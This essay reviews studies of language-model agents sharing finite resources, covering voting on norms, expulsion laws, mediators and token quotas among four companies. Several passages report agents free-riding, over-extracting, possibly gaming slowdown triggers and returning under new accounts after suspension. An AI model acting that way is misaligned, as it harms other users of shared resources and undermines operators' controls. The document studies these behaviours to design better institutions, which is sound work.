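When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, the results under repetition hardly changed. This doesn't test the repeated-game condition, because their payoffs put the threshold for that chance at 0.5, well below every value they tried. They also prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But everyone acting selfishly is still an equilibrium, so these mechanisms make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

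The results in the last column look like the opposite of what Willis and colleagues found, possibly because their games had no mechanism to make selfishness less rewarding. Nobody has shown that mediators or contracts written by language models still work in groups of 64, where selfish strategies took over most strongly.

### Agents that vote on rules

GovSim gave its agents the resource's regrowth rate. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) made agents infer it from results. The agents could punish each other at a loss to themselves, could see how well others were doing, and voted each round on a norm written in plain language. A run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or any agent starved, so groups could also fail by taking too little.

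Gupta and colleagues removed the voting and the information about others' success, separately and together. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and those with only the information lasted 18. Groups with only the vote lasted 27, or 38 if they started with selfish instructions. Seeing who did best may have encouraged agents to copy whoever was overusing the resource.

The evidence on sanctions is weaker. In a simulation of simple rule-following agents, cooperation declined after Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment. But they left punishment on in all the language-model runs, so those runs can't show whether it helped.

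In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents each needed 7 fish a round for 12 rounds and could write laws as short programs. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tested each law and usually showed voters its immediate effects. Laws that won a majority applied automatically from then on. Rehm ran eight models five times in each setting.

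When the lake could yield 50 fish a round, no agent starved in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. The difference could be chance, since it isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. When the yield shrank to 28, enough for four agents, laws made almost no difference (0% and 2.5%).

The agents proposed laws that would have reduced demand by expelling someone, but voted most of them down. Across all the standard runs with laws, they passed 35% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of expulsions whose preview named who would be expelled. Rehm then put versions of one law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named who would be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A difference remained even when voters were shown the full program.

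In the shrinking lake, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did a starting reserve of 100 fish. Every group that succeeded with extended reasoning had expelled someone, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members. The reserve was enough to cover the final shortfall of 7 fish a round for 14 rounds.

Losing access to an endpoint is less severe than being expelled from the only lake, so companies might vote differently. They would still benefit from keeping some capacity in reserve and agreeing on how to ration before a shortage. They should test each proposed rule on a simulated shortage as well as on today's load before voting, so that everyone can see who would lose access.

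### Restraint in the models or institutions around them

Developers can try to build restraint into each model, through training or instructions, or build institutions that make restraint worthwhile. Restraint built into the model doesn't depend on meters, contracts or courts, so it can work where agents meet strangers and nobody can enforce a rule. It can also take little effort to add, as with the extra sentence in GovSim.

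How well an institution works also depends on the models that use it. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that the players had voted for, and Rehm's agents rejected laws that might have saved them. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with a fast-growing resource, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish starting instructions explained 2%. Operators may therefore gain more from choosing a model carefully than from only writing a more altruistic prompt.

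In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents need institutions because even individually aligned agents can produce unsafe outcomes when they share finite resources. Their presentation sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, but the endpoint example illustrates the problem, since agents A to D all do useful work for their owners and still waste a third of the value.

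Owners can also undo restraint among agents. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation whose agents respect a shared resource is quickly "out-extracted" by those whose agents don't. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the owners' choice of agents as a game in its own right. In their bargaining example, each of two owners chooses a strong or a cheap model, and the second owner can add a tool that improves its bargaining position. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model, the second owner adds the tool, and each gets 3.90 units.

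If a platform bans the tool, the first owner gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second owner loses slightly and would vote against the ban unless the first shared some of its gain. Owners of heavily used agents may resist limits at the endpoint for the same reason.

Better reasoning probably won't stop agents from free-riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and others, reported that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues found selfish play in newer models with and without reasoning, but they had told every model to maximise its own score. Their result shows how models behave when owners ask them to be selfish, not necessarily how they behave by default.

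Institutions seem more worthwhile than building restraint into the models wherever someone can measure use and penalize the owner for a breach. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, institutions worked better as users switched to more profitable models, which is when voluntary restraint tends to disappear. But that evidence comes from small games with perfect enforcement. Where enforcement is impossible, restraint in the model may be the only protection.

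### Sharing across organisations

Reid and colleagues' framework, written for the Australian government and dated August 2026, applies these ideas to agents from different organisations. In one example, agents share a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent gains by saving credits, so the pool runs out early and every task stops, including those of agents that used little.

Suppose the four companies share 100 million tokens a day. B, C and D each use 2 million an hour, and A uses half a million. The tokens run out after about 15 hours, so A's customers get no answers for the rest of the day, even though A would have used only 12 million in the whole day. If each company instead has a quota of 25 million, A can work all day, while the others run out after 12.5 hours unless they slow down.

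The framework assigns some controls to an agreement between the organisations and others to the infrastructure they share:

| Control | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Usage limits in each agent's permissions | Each owner, under a contract with the others |
| Joint tests of all the agents in a simulation | The owners together |
| Prices, quotas or rationing | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure |
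| Automatic slowing or pausing when total use gets too high | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure |
| Verified identities and a log that nobody can secretly alter | The infrastructure operator, with each owner signing its own records |
| Decisions on disputed conduct | An arbitrator named in the contract |

Enforcing a contract is slow, and an arbitrator may rule on D's overuse weeks after A's customers have given up. Quotas built into the infrastructure take effect at once. If the provider can set a separate limit for each company on the account, the four companies should ask for those limits first. They then have an allocator and can choose the limits using one of the schemes from earlier sections.

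Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the conditions for automatic slowdowns secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy conflicts with Ostrom's emphasis on rules that users help to make, and a company can't contest a penalty if it doesn't know the rule. The companies could publish the quotas and penalties and hide only the timing of spot checks. A general pause would punish A for D's overuse, so the system should first slow the agents that have exceeded their quotas.

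A signed record shows that an owner stands by its account of what its agent did, but doesn't prove that the account is true. The provider's meter is better evidence of how much the agent used.

For open environments, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as possibly hostile and limiting what one's own agents can do. Shared identity registries and reputation systems could eventually support some common rules, but Reid and colleagues say this infrastructure is still largely immature. Reputation was the weakest mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, so a public record of past behaviour may not be enough.

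### Signs of failure

Each company can see its own agents but not the pattern across all four. Someone has to combine the records, and these signs deserve attention:

- **The shared budget runs out earlier each day.** Either the quotas are too high for the number of agents or someone is exceeding them.
- **One owner's share grows while total use stays flat.** When the greedy newcomer joined GovSim, the equality score dropped from 94 to 72 out of 100, while the share of harvests above the sustainable limit rose only from 11% to 16%. An operator who counted only breaches could have missed most of the change.
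- **An owner keeps exceeding its limit after a penalty.** The penalty may be smaller than the gain, or it may come too late.
- **Capacity stays idle while work waits.** Limits can be too strict. Some GPT-4-turbo agents in GovSim argued for catches below the sustainable level.
- **Many agents change their load at the same moment.** They may share a model or be reacting to the same signal.
- **New accounts appear soon after a suspension.** The suspended owner may have returned under another name.
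- **An owner's records disagree with the provider's meter.** This could be a difference in how they count tokens, so the arbitrator should check before anyone imposes a penalty.
- **Most appeals succeed.** The meter may be unreliable, or the other owners may be accusing a rival to get its capacity.
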